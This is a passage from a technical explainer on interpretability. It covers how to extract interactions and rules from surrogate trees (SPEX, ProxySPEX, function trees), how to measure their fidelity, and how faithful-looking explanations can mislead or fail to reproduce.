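A single word's coefficient has the opposite sign to the word's effect. Keeping word 1 changes χ₁ from +1 to −1, so a coefficient of −1/4 means that keeping the word raises the average output by 0.5. For a pair, multiplying the coefficient by 4 gives the difference of differences, which is 1 here. For a group of k words, the multiplier is (−2)ᵏ. If the text has other words, the result is an average over all the ways of keeping or masking them.

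A program can find the coefficients by working up from the leaves. The expansion of a leaf is its value. At a split on word i, suppose a term has coefficient a on the branch where word i is masked and b on the branch where it is kept. The combined tree has coefficient (a + b)/2 for that term and (a − b)/2 for the same term multiplied by χᵢ. In the example, the lower split has leaves 0 and 1, so its expansion is 1/2 − χ₂/2. Combining this with the 0 leaf on the other side of the top split gives the four terms above.

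Adding the coefficients of several trees gives the expansion of their sum, and some interactions cancel. Suppose another tree outputs 1 only when the text keeps word 1 and masks word 2. Its expansion is (1 − χ₁ + χ₂ − χ₁χ₂)/4. Both trees contain an interaction between the two words, but their sum, (1 − χ₁)/2, depends only on word 1. Adding coefficients therefore performs the previous section's four-leaf comparison for every pair of inputs across all the trees.

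### SPEX and the search for large terms

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, illustrate the need for interactions with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails". Some invented scores, where higher means more positive, show how this can happen:

| | "fails" masked | "fails" kept |
|---|---|---|
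| "never" masked | 0 | −1 |
| "never" kept | 0 | 2 |

Keeping "fails" lowers the score by 1 when "never" is absent and raises it by 2 when "never" is present. On average it raises the score by 0.5, so a linear copy gives "fails" a mildly positive weight. The two effects differ by 3, and the coefficient of the pair is 0.75. Without that term, the R² for these four scores is only 0.53.

A text of n words has 2ⁿ possible terms, and AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) notes that this growth rules out an exhaustive search. SPEX relies on most coefficients being close to zero and on the large ones usually involving fewer than five inputs.

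The program chooses the masks so that the terms fall into groups, and the queries give only the total of the coefficients in each group. If a group has just one large term, the program must still find which words that term contains. Switching word 1 between kept and masked reverses the sign of only the terms that contain χ₁. By switching well-chosen sets of words, the program can identify the large term's words from the pattern of reversals. Kang and colleagues take these sets from an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages sent over noisy channels.

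SPEX was tested on film reviews and two question-answering tasks. On long inputs, it reproduced the models' outputs up to about 20% more faithfully than methods without interactions. Older interaction methods were competitive on short inputs, but they check every group of parts up to a chosen size, so their running time grew rapidly with input length. SPEX still needs many queries, around 20,000 for an input with 100 parts.

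### ProxySPEX step by step

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, replace the designed masks and the decoding with boosted trees:

1. Take one input, such as a film review, and mask random parts of it. On average, each mask hides half the parts.
2. Query the teacher with each masked version and record a number. For a classifier, this is the score of a class. For a model that writes answers, it measures how readily the model would still produce its original answer.
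3. Fit boosted trees that predict this number from the list of kept and masked parts. Cross-validation chooses the settings, including the number of trees (500, 1,000 or 5,000) and their maximum depth (3, 5 or unlimited).
4. Extract the Fourier coefficients from the trees and keep the largest.
5. Optionally, re-estimate the kept coefficients by regression on the recorded outputs, if this lowers the cross-validation error.

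A term can contain only inputs that occur together on some branch, so trees of depth 3 can't represent an interaction of four words.

Boosted trees also choose their splits greedily, so they can miss pure interactions such as exclusive-or. ProxySPEX works because, when a group such as {1, 2, 3} has a large coefficient in these models, a smaller group inside it, such as {1, 2} or {1}, usually has one too. The smaller group gives the trees a useful first split. On film reviews and image captions, Butler and colleagues took the largest terms, dropped one input at a time, and found that more than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the largest terms. They had found these terms with SPEX, so the trees didn't create the pattern. In a simulation with ten interactions of five inputs each and no smaller terms, boosted trees did poorly.

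### Queries and fidelity

For an input with n parts, Butler and colleagues made α · n · log₂(n) queries, with α between 2 and 8. The table shows the number of queries per example at α = 8.

| Task | Parts masked | Parts per example | Teacher | Queries at α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Words | 256–512 | DistilBERT | 16,384–36,864 |
| HotpotQA (questions on several articles) | Sentences | 64–128 | Llama | 3,072–7,168 |
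| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | Words | 256–512 | Llama | 16,384–36,864 |
| MS-COCO (images with captions) | Image patches and words | 60–85 | CLIP | about 2,800–4,400 |

The paper gives the size of the Llama models as 8 billion parameters in the main text but names a 3-billion-parameter version in the appendix. All the teacher models are small by 2026 standards.

The linear baseline was the lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Across the four tasks, ProxySPEX's fidelity, measured by R² on 1,000 new masks per example, was on average about 15% to 25% higher than the lasso's. The lasso levelled off as the number of queries grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving. SPEX caught up with the lasso only at the larger query counts. On film reviews and captions, ProxySPEX matched the fidelity of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. It was only about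 three times faster for reviews and five times faster for captions, because fitting the trees also takes time.

These figures measure how well the trees predict the teacher's response to texts with about half their words missing. In another test, which stayed closer to the original text, the researchers used each method to choose parts to remove and measured how much the teacher's output changed. Removing the parts chosen with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen with the lasso.

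For reviews and captions, keeping only about 200 terms gave the same fidelity as keeping the full expansion. This is a very short description of the teacher's behaviour, since a text of 512 words has 130,816 possible pairs, but it is still a long list for a person to read. Butler and colleagues did not report the same check for the two question-answering tasks.

They compared boosted trees, random forests and neural networks as copies of the original model, and boosted trees did best on the film reviews. They didn't test one tree on its own. The arithmetic at the start of this section suggests that it would do badly unless a few words determined the output.

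### What the interactions have revealed

The sign of an interaction shows whether parts of the input reinforce each other or repeat the same information. When Kang and colleagues asked a vision-language model to describe a photograph of a dog with a basketball, patches showing the dog interacted positively with patches showing the ball. Patches of the dog interacted negatively with each other, because once one was visible, another added less.

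Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, an altered trolley problem in which the trolley heads away from the five people. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found a negative interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". They suggest that the model had overfitted to the familiar version. That is plausible, but the interaction shows only that these words together pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Testing the explanation would require rewording the puzzle and seeing whether the errors disappear.

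The on/off inputs can be parts of a model instead of words. Butler and colleagues used 96 attention heads, components of a Llama model that combine information from different parts of the text. They switched off random subsets of the heads 5,000 times and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. When they used the fitted terms to choose which heads to keep, the model was more accurate on the remaining questions than when they used the lasso. This is better evidence than fidelity that the terms are useful, although it comes from one model and one subject.

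For HotpotQA, human annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question, and SPEX recovered more of these than other interaction methods did. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), an assessment of interpretability methods, objects that the annotators marked only a set of sentences, not the interactions between them. Agreement with such a set shows that a method finds relevant sentences but not that it combines them as people do. The assessment also notes the small number of data sets and the lack of a demonstrated way to use the interactions to improve the model's reasoning.

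### Correcting the copy

The terms from ProxySPEX belong to the boosted trees, even when the extraction is exact. ProxySHAP, a direct successor that Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, introduced in May 2026, tries to correct for this. It uses the identity

interaction in the teacher = interaction in the copy + interaction in (teacher − copy)

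The program calculates the middle part exactly from the trees and estimates the last part from the copy's errors on the masks it has already queried. It also calculates each interaction directly from the leaves, which avoids the Fourier expansion, where the amount of computation can grow as 4ᵈ for trees of depth d.

The correction relies on a noisy estimate from the errors. For Shapley interactions, which are a weighted average of the difference of differences over the states of the other inputs, the bound on the noise grows in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of queries, where n is the number of inputs and k is the size of the interaction. With 300 inputs, nᵏ⁻¹ is 300 for pairs and 90,000 for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. For a long review, one would usually have to accept the copy's interactions without correction.

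ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 data sets. In many of these, the researchers knew the teacher's true interactions, for instance because they could try all combinations of up to 25 inputs. This comparison is more informative than one based on fidelity, which only measures how well the copy's predictions match the teacher's. Many of the teachers were boosted trees, which may favor a tree-based copy, but ProxySHAP also had lower error for language, vision and graph networks.

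The approach can also work without trees. Thies and colleagues found that a linear equation with added interaction terms was competitive with trees on small problems and sometimes better. *PolySHAP*, by Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, also fits polynomials with interaction terms, but uses them to estimate each input's share of a prediction. Such equations become impractical with many inputs because the number of possible terms grows quickly.

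### Function trees

The function trees that Friedman introduced in 2024 also break a model into main effects and interactions, but they handle numerical inputs directly and describe the model over all cases. Each node holds a curve that depends on one input, rather than a split. A node's contribution is the product of all the curves on the path from the top of the tree down to that node, and the prediction is a constant plus the contributions of all the nodes.

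In the tree for x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, the function from earlier sections, one node holds x₁ and another holds 4x₂. A node below the 4x₂ node holds 0.75x₃ and contributes 4x₂ · 0.75x₃ = 3x₂x₃, so the interaction appears as a path with two different inputs. The program grows the tree by repeatedly adding the node that most improves the fit, then readjusts all the existing curves.

The same interaction can be spread over several nodes, so Friedman measures it on the whole model using partial dependence. As in the H-statistic, he subtracts the separate effects of the inputs from their joint effect, and for three inputs he also subtracts the effects of the pairs. The interaction's strength is the standard deviation of what remains divided by the standard deviation of the model's output. In the example, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the interaction of x₂ and x₃ has a strength of 0.39.

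The product form makes these averages quick to compute. For a simulation with 30 inputs, Friedman estimates that checking every group of up to four inputs by ordinary queries would take about 36 days on a laptop. Growing the function tree took 14.5 seconds, and calculating the interactions that remained after screening took another half second.

### Spurious interactions in the teacher or the copy

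Friedman used that simulation to test how well function trees copy other models. The true function depends on ten of the inputs and includes interactions among up to three of them. Each error in the table is the size of a typical miss divided by the standard deviation of the values being matched.

| Teacher | Teacher's error against the true function | Copy's error against the teacher | Interactions absent from the true function |
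|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, numerical outcome | 0.14 | 0.13 | Very few |
| Random forest, numerical outcome | 0.17 | 0.053 | Several of three inputs |
| XGBoost, yes-or-no outcome | 0.39 | 0.19 | Several of two and three inputs |

He attributes the spurious interactions to the teachers but did not test this separately. For the random forest, he is probably right. An interaction that exists only in the copy is part of the copy's error, which is just 0.053. If the inputs were independent, such an interaction couldn't be stronger than that, but the relevant inputs had correlations of 0.5, so the limit is only approximate. However, a function tree fitted directly to the simulated data showed almost no spurious interactions. The copy of the numerical XGBoost model also showed almost none, even though it was less exact than the copy of the forest.

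The yes-or-no case is less clear. An error of 0.19 leaves more room for the copy to add weak interactions of its own. The teacher had also learned much less about the true function because it saw only yes-or-no outcomes. It could easily have contained interactions that the true function doesn't have. None of the three teachers was a neural network.

One could settle the question by querying the teacher directly and checking whether the difference of differences for two inputs changes when the third goes from low to high. Friedman checks doubtful interactions by growing the function tree again with the interaction forbidden. Doing this with a copy would show whether it matches the teacher less well without the interaction.

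The error in each term can be limited more tightly for ProxySPEX, because random masks make the inputs independent. The squared errors of all the Fourier coefficients then add up to the copy's mean squared error, which at an R² of 0.9 is a tenth of the variance of the teacher's outputs. A term that accounts for a fifth of that variance must therefore be at least partly real, but one that accounts for 1% could be entirely an error of the copy, as could many of the smaller terms in a list of 200.

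### Strengths instead of rules

Unlike a single tree, these methods give a signed number for each interaction. Researchers don't have to find four comparable leaves or worry about which input the tree split on first. Random masks also remove the correlations that can reverse the sign of an effect in an ordinary tree.

In a single tree, one branch explains each prediction and can be read as a short rule. Boosted trees give no such rule, because every tree contributes to every prediction, and even the reduced expansion is a sum of some 200 positive and negative terms. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to parse than separate scores for each input. Terms also don't have coverage in the sense that rules do, because each term contributes to the sum for every mask.

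ProxySPEX also explains one input at a time. The interaction it finds between "never" and "fails" applies to one review, and the next review needs new queries and new trees. A hockey tree, by contrast, describes the network's values for all the shots. To learn how a language model generally treats double negatives, someone would have to repeat the analysis on many texts and decide which terms in different texts count as the same interaction.

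## Why rules can look more faithful than they are

A fidelity score is an average over a whole tree and a set of test cases. People reading a rule usually want to know whether that rule is accurate, whether the network uses these inputs at all, or whether the pattern holds in the real world. A tree with a fidelity above 0.9 can still mislead them about any of these.

### The score belongs to the whole tree

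Sun and colleagues report a correlation of 0.994 between the network's values for hockey shots and their tree's. That figure describes the whole tree, which has at least 726 leaves, each with its own linear equation. The published rules come from a few nodes and compare only the average values there, leaving out the equations that help produce the high correlation.

For soccer, we can estimate how much fidelity a fragment of the tree keeps. Giving every shot the same value produces an error of 0.1365, or a variance of 0.0186. The tree's first split, on whether an opponent blocked the shot, removes 0.0152 of that variance. Using only the two averages from this split therefore approximates the network with an R² of about 0.82 and a typical error of about 0.06. That is good for two rules, but the full tree's error is 0.005, less than a tenth as large.

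The ranking of inputs can mislead in a similar way. In the hockey tree, the variance reductions for the ten leading inputs add up to 0.162, although the network's outputs have a total variance of only about 0.019. The sum can exceed the total only if each split's reduction is measured within its own node and not weighted by the number of shots that reach it. A split that separates 200 shots can then count as much as one that separates all 150,000. This may be part of the reason that time remaining, with 248 splits, ranks first.

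The simplest remedy is to report each rule's own error, as in the seven-step procedure for writing out rules. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists several versions of this. When the teacher outputs classes, one can report a rule's precision, which is the share of cases satisfying the rule that the teacher assigns to the rule's class. One can also calculate fidelity separately for each class, so that a common class doesn't hide errors on a rare one. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends flagging regions where a global copy is unreliable, since it may smooth over differences between regions. If the user gives the software *ReasonX* the network along with the mimic tree, it calculates the fidelity of individual contrastive rules, which describe what would have led to a different class.

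Each rule's error is easy to measure, even for a small leaf, because one can query the neural network on as many extra cases as necessary. The error should be calculated from the rule as printed, not from a leaf equation that the rule leaves out.

### A high average can hide an interaction

Take the teacher x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃ again, with independent inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each input has a variance of 1/3, so the three terms have these variances:

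| Term | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| 4x₂ | 16 × 1/3 | 5.33 |
| 3x₂x₃ | 9 × 1/3 × 1/3 | 1.00 |

The terms are uncorrelated, because positive and negative values of x₃ cancel out, so the total variance is 6.67. The best linear copy, x₁ + 4x₂, misses only the product, so

R² = 1 − 1/6.67 = 0.85

This copy contains no interaction, so x₂ has the same effect in it whatever the value of x₃.

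The score can also rise when the copy handles x₂ and x₃ no better. Suppose the teacher has ten more inputs, each with a weight of 4 and no interactions. They add 53.3 to the variance of the teacher's output, and a linear copy reproduces their effect perfectly. Its R² rises to 1 − 1/60, or about 0.98, although the interaction it misses is as strong as before.

An interaction that affects few cases is even easier to miss. Suppose the teacher's output is 4x₂ for 99% of cases but −4x₂ for the remaining 1%, perhaps patients with a rare condition. The best linear copy that ignores the condition is 3.92x₂. Its R² is 0.96, but it gets the direction of x₂'s effect wrong for every patient with the condition.

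The same reasoning gives a limit for the hockey tree, whose typical error is 0.0144. Suppose all of that error came from one missing interaction between two independent yes-or-no inputs, each "yes" half the time. The missing term would add 0.0144 to the output when the inputs match and subtract it when they differ, so the difference of differences would be 4 × 0.0144, or about 0.058. The tree could therefore lack an interaction of nearly six percentage points and still have a correlation of 0.994 with the network. In practice, the error is probably spread over many smaller errors.

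The four-query check from the section on reading interactions is a much more reliable way to find interactions the copy misses than setting a higher fidelity target. For the three-term function, with −1 and 1 as the low and high values, the check gives 12 for the teacher and zero for the linear copy. It is sensible to start with the cases where the copy's error is largest.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) argues more generally for such checks. A tool that runs the model on an edited input and reports the result is faithful by construction, because it estimates nothing. Surrogates and other approximations need checking against the model before anyone treats them as decisive. But a direct query answers only a local question, such as whether a particular edit changes the decision, so it can't replace a tree as an overview. The two work well together, because the tree can be used to choose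 what to check.

### Two measures of fidelity can disagree

How good a copy looks also depends on the measure used, as in the 2018 Mountain Car results of Liu and colleagues. Scores closer to zero are better. The researchers designed the linear model U-tree themselves.

| Model | Typical error against the network | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| M5 model tree | 0.236 | −178.7 |
| M5 regression tree | 0.366 | −200.0 |
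| CART regression tree | 0.548 | −157.2 |
| Linear model U-tree | 0.944 | −154.6 |
| Network | – | −126.4 |

The two trees with the largest errors played best, partly because the M5 trees fitted early blunders as closely as good play. But a small error can also do more damage than a large one, because the player picks the action with the highest value, so only the order of the values matters. Suppose the network gives −30.0 for pushing left and −29.8 for pushing right. If a copy gives −29.9 for left and −30.0 for right, it is off by at most 0.2, but the player pushes the wrong way. With a copy that gives −31.0 for left and −30.8 for right, the player still pushes right, even though both values are off by a full point.

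The tree with the smallest error sometimes also gets the best score, as the linear model U-tree did on Cart Pole among the trees that learned from the same log. Liu and colleagues point out that a perfect copy would play exactly like the network, but an approximate copy may play very differently.

Counting how often the tree and the network choose the same action avoids the problem with the order of values but has other problems. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) used trees to mimic a network that operates a simulated power grid with 14 substations. When a line is close to overheating, the network can choose among 219 actions, but two of them dominate its choices. A tree with 100 leaves matched the network's top-ranked action in 78.3% of test states. Agreement was 99.9% on a looser measure that considers the top three actions.

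Both figures are less impressive than they look. The tree's largest leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always recommends action 147, which changes the connections at substation 8. If the test states are spread over the leaves in the same way, the other 99 leaves can contribute at most 10.4 percentage points to the 78.3%. The single rule "always choose action 147" would then match the network at least 67.9% of the time. The top-three measure is also easy to satisfy when two actions are so common.

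*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this kind of easy agreement:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement, and c is the agreement expected if the two models chose each action as often as they do but independently of each other. Under the same assumption about the test states, the tree recommends action 147 in at least 89.6% of them and the network in at least 67.9%. So c is at least 0.61 and κ is at most 0.45, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

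Agreement is also a poor guide to how well a copy performs. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a random forest on the same data, and it matched the network's top-ranked action in only 63.3% of states. Yet the forest and the tree each kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network they had copied.

They suggest several reasons why the copies did better. The network's training was probably incomplete, and it picks actions partly at random, whereas the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. The tree also learned only from states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. Letting the network always take its top-ranked action would show how much the randomness matters. A tree that performs much better than the network is behaving differently from it, which is a drawback when the tree is meant to explain the network,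 even if it makes a better controller. The tree can also be unsafe despite its better average; in one episode, it briefly pushed a line more than 20% over its limit.

The measure should match the intended use. If the tree is meant to explain the network's choices, one can report κ alongside the agreement rate. When the network assigns values to actions, one can also report how much value is lost by following the tree's choice instead of the network's. In the Mountain Car example above, the copy with the small error loses 0.2 and the copy with the large error loses nothing. Someone who wants to use the tree as a controller has to test it by running it on the task.

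### Identical predictions from different inputs

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity, meaning it matches all of a model's predictions, and still be "potentially misleading" about which inputs the model uses. They divide the inputs into those a user wants a model to use, those the user considers unacceptable, and those the user doesn't care about. An explanation is potentially misleading if the inputs it shows would lead the user to accept a model that they would reject if they saw the inputs the model actually uses.

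Two inputs are enough to prove that rules can look more faithful than they are. In the proof, x₁ is an acceptable input, x₂ is not, and the two are always equal. The model outputs 1 when x₂ is at least zero, and the explanation outputs 1 when x₁ is at least zero, so they agree on every case that can occur even though they use different inputs.

A version with yes-or-no inputs makes it easier to see what goes wrong. Suppose a bank's network rejects everyone from a certain ethnic group (x₂ = 1), and everyone in that group, and nobody else, lives in the north of the town (x₁ = 1). A mimic tree might split on the address instead:

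| Lives in the north (x₁) | In the group (x₂) | Share of applicants | Network rejects | Rule "reject if in the north" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50% | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0% | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | 0% | No | Yes |

The rule's fidelity is 100% on real applicants and 0% on the two combinations of address and group that never occur. If address and group matched for only 98% of applicants, fidelity would be 98%, which would still reassure most readers.

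Lakkaraju and Bastani also give a more general condition, which covers inputs that are only partly interchangeable. Let e be the error of the best unrestricted explanation. Let r be the disagreement between the model and the best alternative model that uses only acceptable inputs. Let a be the extra error from explaining that alternative with acceptable inputs only. If the model is one that the user would reject, a potentially misleading explanation exists whenever

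e + 2r + a ≤ the largest error the user will accept

The proof goes from the model to the alternative and back, so the disagreement r counts twice. With e = 2%, r = 3% and a = 1%, anyone who accepts a fidelity of 91% can be misled.

Researchers built explanations for a classifier that predicts whether defendants released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The data covered about 32,000 defendants and 37 inputs. The classifier was itself a readable set of rules, so the researchers could verify that it used race and gender. An explanation that included both had a fidelity of 98.9%, while two that left both out still reached 98.2% and 97.3%. Nobody could tell from these scores which explanation hid the use of race. People with legal training who saw only an explanation often trusted the classifier when the explanation omitted race and gender.

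This can happen without anyone intending it. When Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled each input in turn to see how much it mattered, the power-grid neural network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree depended mainly on how the equipment was connected. They note that the tree's rules may be easier for operators to check but may fail when the same connections occur under different electrical conditions. Shuffling can give misleading results when inputs are correlated, so this comparison is only suggestive. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar problem with open language models that stand in for closed ones. Two models can make matching predictions but differ in how much each part of the input matters.

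To test a rule for this, one can keep the inputs it uses, shuffle all the others among the cases, and run the network again. In the bank example, this keeps each applicant's address and reassigns group membership at random. The network's decisions then match the rule only half the time. Changing group membership for one applicant at a time also works, and directly shows that it affects the decision. Both tests use combinations that never occurred in training, so the network's outputs for them may be accidents of training. Those outputs still matter if the network will be used where address and group don't go together.

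A stricter standard comes from Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*. These models take a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows without further training. The researchers looked for simple rules that describe how each model turns its internal values into a prediction. They call a rule faithful if it meets four criteria:

1. Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's, averaged over the data sets.
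2. Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's.
3. Cohen's kappa between its predictions and the model's is at least 0.8 on held-out cases.
4. It still holds after an intervention that preserves only the parts of the model named in the rule.

For the model TabPFNv2, the rule is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the attention each row receives in one late layer. This rule met all four criteria on 40 of 49 data sets. For TabICLv2, the rule chooses the class whose average internal representation is closest to that of the new row, and it met all four on 43. A voting rule for a third model, Mitra, had a correlation of 0.89 but failed the second criterion, with an accuracy gap of 4.5 points.

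A rule with the wrong inputs could pass the first three criteria, since they compare only outputs. The fourth addresses this. When Biloš and colleagues replaced the attention in TabPFNv2's late layer with equal attention to every row, accuracy dropped from 0.87 to 0.49, about the same as always guessing the most common class. The model therefore depends on the original attention pattern, but other parts may also contribute, especially with many classes, where the vote matches the model less closely. Even after these tests, Biloš and colleagues describe their rules as "not claims about internal computation".

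The cut-offs are conventional, but moving those for correlation and accuracy by 0.05 changed the counts by only a few data sets. Mimic trees split on inputs rather than internal parts of the model, so the shuffling test above is the closest equivalent to the fourth criterion. The test only requires querying the model, whereas changing attention requires access to its internals.

### Faithful to the network but wrong about the world

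Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, compared simple copies of networks with real outcomes. All the copies were linear equations, not trees. On a data set of medical insurance costs, the copy had an R² of 0.92 against the network. The R² values against the actual costs were:

| Model | R² against actual costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained directly on the data | 0.78 |
| Linear copy of the network | 0.67 |

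The copy matched the network closely but predicted costs less well than a linear model that never used the network.

This is possible because the copy's errors in matching the network are added to the network's own errors. If the variance of the actual costs is 1, an R² of 0.87 means the network's mean squared error is 0.13. Assuming the network's outputs have a variance of about 0.87, the copy's mean squared error against those outputs is 0.07. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, they would add up to 0.20, for an R² of about 0.80. In the worst case, they would always be in the same direction, and the R² would fall to about 0.61. The actual R² of 0.67 is much closer to the worst case, so the copy's errors against the network were mostly in the same direction as the network's own errors.

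Eshbaugh also tested copies on unusual inputs. The network learned to predict California house prices from the middle 80% of homes by income, and the tests included homes at the lowest and highest incomes, which were not in its training data.

| Homes by income | Copy's R² against the network | Network's error against real prices | Copy's error against real prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
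| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

At the low end, the copy no longer described the network well, and a test on ordinary homes would not have revealed this. At the high end, fidelity stayed the same, but the network became so inaccurate that the copy predicted prices better than the network did. The stable fidelity score therefore did not show that the network had become unreliable.

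Craven and Shavlik found that mimic trees did better than trees grown on the data on all four of their problems, so these results don't show that mimic trees are usually worse. A linear equation also can't represent interactions, so it may lose the patterns that make a network more accurate. Trees have a different weakness. Beyond the range of the training cases, a tree with constant leaves keeps predicting the value of its outermost leaf, and a model tree extends that leaf's line, regardless of what the network does there.

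Researchers who use the rules to make claims about the world should check them against real outcomes and compare them with a simple model trained directly on the data. If the copy does worse than the simple model, as with the insurance costs, they should use the simple model to describe the data and the copy to describe the network. Testing on inputs from the edges of the data is worthwhile for both purposes.

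### Proving that the tree and the network are identical

A stronger option is to require the tree to match the network on every possible input. This is possible in principle for networks made of *ReLU* units, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with one such unit:

1 + 2 · max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The unit is either on or off, and in each state the network is a linear equation. So this tree is an exact copy:

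- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, predict 1 + 2x₁ − 2x₂.
- If x₁ − x₂ < 0, predict 1.

Larger networks work the same way, with one test for each unit. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree with linear equations in its leaves, but notes that finding and storing all the regions is difficult. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives an algorithm for networks that choose among actions.

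The resulting trees are rarely readable. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) turns a network with n units into a tree of depth n, so two layers of 1,000 units each could require up to 2,000 tests per prediction. Each test uses a weighted sum, often of all the inputs, instead of a single input such as time remaining. The number of leaves can grow even faster. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M units can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, which is about a million leaves for 20 units. Many combinations of on and off units are impossible in a given network, so the actual tree is smaller, but a network of useful size still usually gives far too many rules to read.

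Checking an existing tree can be hard too. According to Vidal and Ferry, comparing two single trees is fairly quick, because a program can go through their leaves. Deciding whether one tree is equivalent to an ensemble of trees is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. An algorithm for "born-again trees" does find the smallest single tree that exactly matches an ensemble, but it needs so much computation that it is limited to modest problems.

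Restricting the proof to a smaller set of inputs makes it more practical. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) does this for small programs meant to describe parts of a language model. In one task, the model has to choose the right kind of quotation mark. The proposed program agreed with the model on the data set, but a formal check over a larger, bounded set of inputs found a case where the model chose a single quote and the program chose a double one. In a task with brackets, the program matched the model throughout the bounded set, though the proof doesn't cover inputs outside it.

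Vidal and Ferry suggest restricting the proof to plausible inputs, such as regions that contain real data. This saves computation and avoids writing rules for impossible cases. But in the bank example, the only plausible applicants are those whose address and group match. A proof over that region would show that "reject if in the north" is equivalent to the network, even though the network never uses the address. To rule out that explanation, the proof has to include the combinations that don't occur, where the network's answers differ from the rule's.

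## Whether the same rules come out again

A mimic tree can change completely when it is grown again from fresh cases, even if the network and the tree's fidelity stay the same. Suppose the network computes x₁ + x₂ + x₃, where each input is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Splitting on any of the three inputs at the top of the tree reduces the variance equally, so random variation in the sample determines which one is chosen. The other two inputs then tie in each branch. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible trees of depth two, all with an R² of 2/3.

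In half of these trees, the second split uses a different input on each side, as in this one:

- If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, predict 0.5.
- If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, predict 1.5.
- If x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0, predict 1.5.
- If x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 1, predict 2.5.

A reader could easily conclude that x₂ matters only when x₁ is 0, which is an interaction that the teacher doesn't contain.

Exact ties are rare in real networks, but near ties have the same effect when the sample is small. A new split at the top can change every rule, because it changes which cases reach each lower split. Lu and Lee (2022) point out in *Distillation Decision Tree* that a small shift in an early threshold can lead to a large shift further down, or to a split on a different input.

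### New cases or a new network

The extracted rules can change when the same network labels a new set of cases, or when someone retrains the network. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, call the variation from new cases "Monte Carlo variability". Having the network label more cases reduces this variation, but reducing the variation from retraining requires more real training data.

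Rules that change while the network stays fixed are not a reliable account even of that network. If they change only when the network does, they may describe each network correctly but are a weak basis for claims about the world.

The methods below mostly hold the teacher fixed. Zhou, Xu and Hooker mention retraining the teacher on resampled data as a brute-force option, but warn that it may take too much computation and estimate the teacher's uncertainty poorly.

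In *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Lu and Lee (2025) show how much the choice of the model being copied can matter. They built trees to copy a random forest and a support vector machine, both trained on the same Boston house prices. In the tree that copied the random forest, the most important inputs were the residents' social status, the number of rooms and air pollution. In the other tree, crime replaced air pollution in the top three. Lu and Lee consider both explanations valid and suggest that a property consultant choose the one that fits the client's concerns. Each tree may well describe the model it copied, but a client's concerns don't determine what affects prices. Their other suggestion, to give more weight to splits that appear in several trees, is better.

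### Drawing cases until the best split wins

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, take advantage of the fact that a teacher can label as many artificial cases as one wants. At each node, their method works as follows:

1. Take the real cases that reach the node and make small random changes to them, keeping the results within the conditions on the branch. The teacher gives class probabilities for each new case.
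2. Score the candidate splits by the Gini index, 1 − Σp², where p is the share of each class on one side of the split. The index is lower when one class dominates. Candidate thresholds come only from the real cases.
3. Compare the best split with each rival. The size of the gap between their scores, and how much it varies from case to case, give an estimate of the chance that a fresh batch would put the rival ahead.
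4. Add up these chances. The sum is an upper limit on the chance of choosing a different split.
5. If the sum exceeds a chosen tolerance α, draw more cases and repeat. Otherwise, make the split.

If n cases give a chance p of a different choice, the number of cases needed to bring it down to α is about

n′ = n(Z_α / Z_p)²

Here Z_p is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The ratio is squared because the gap relative to its random error grows only with the square root of the number of cases.

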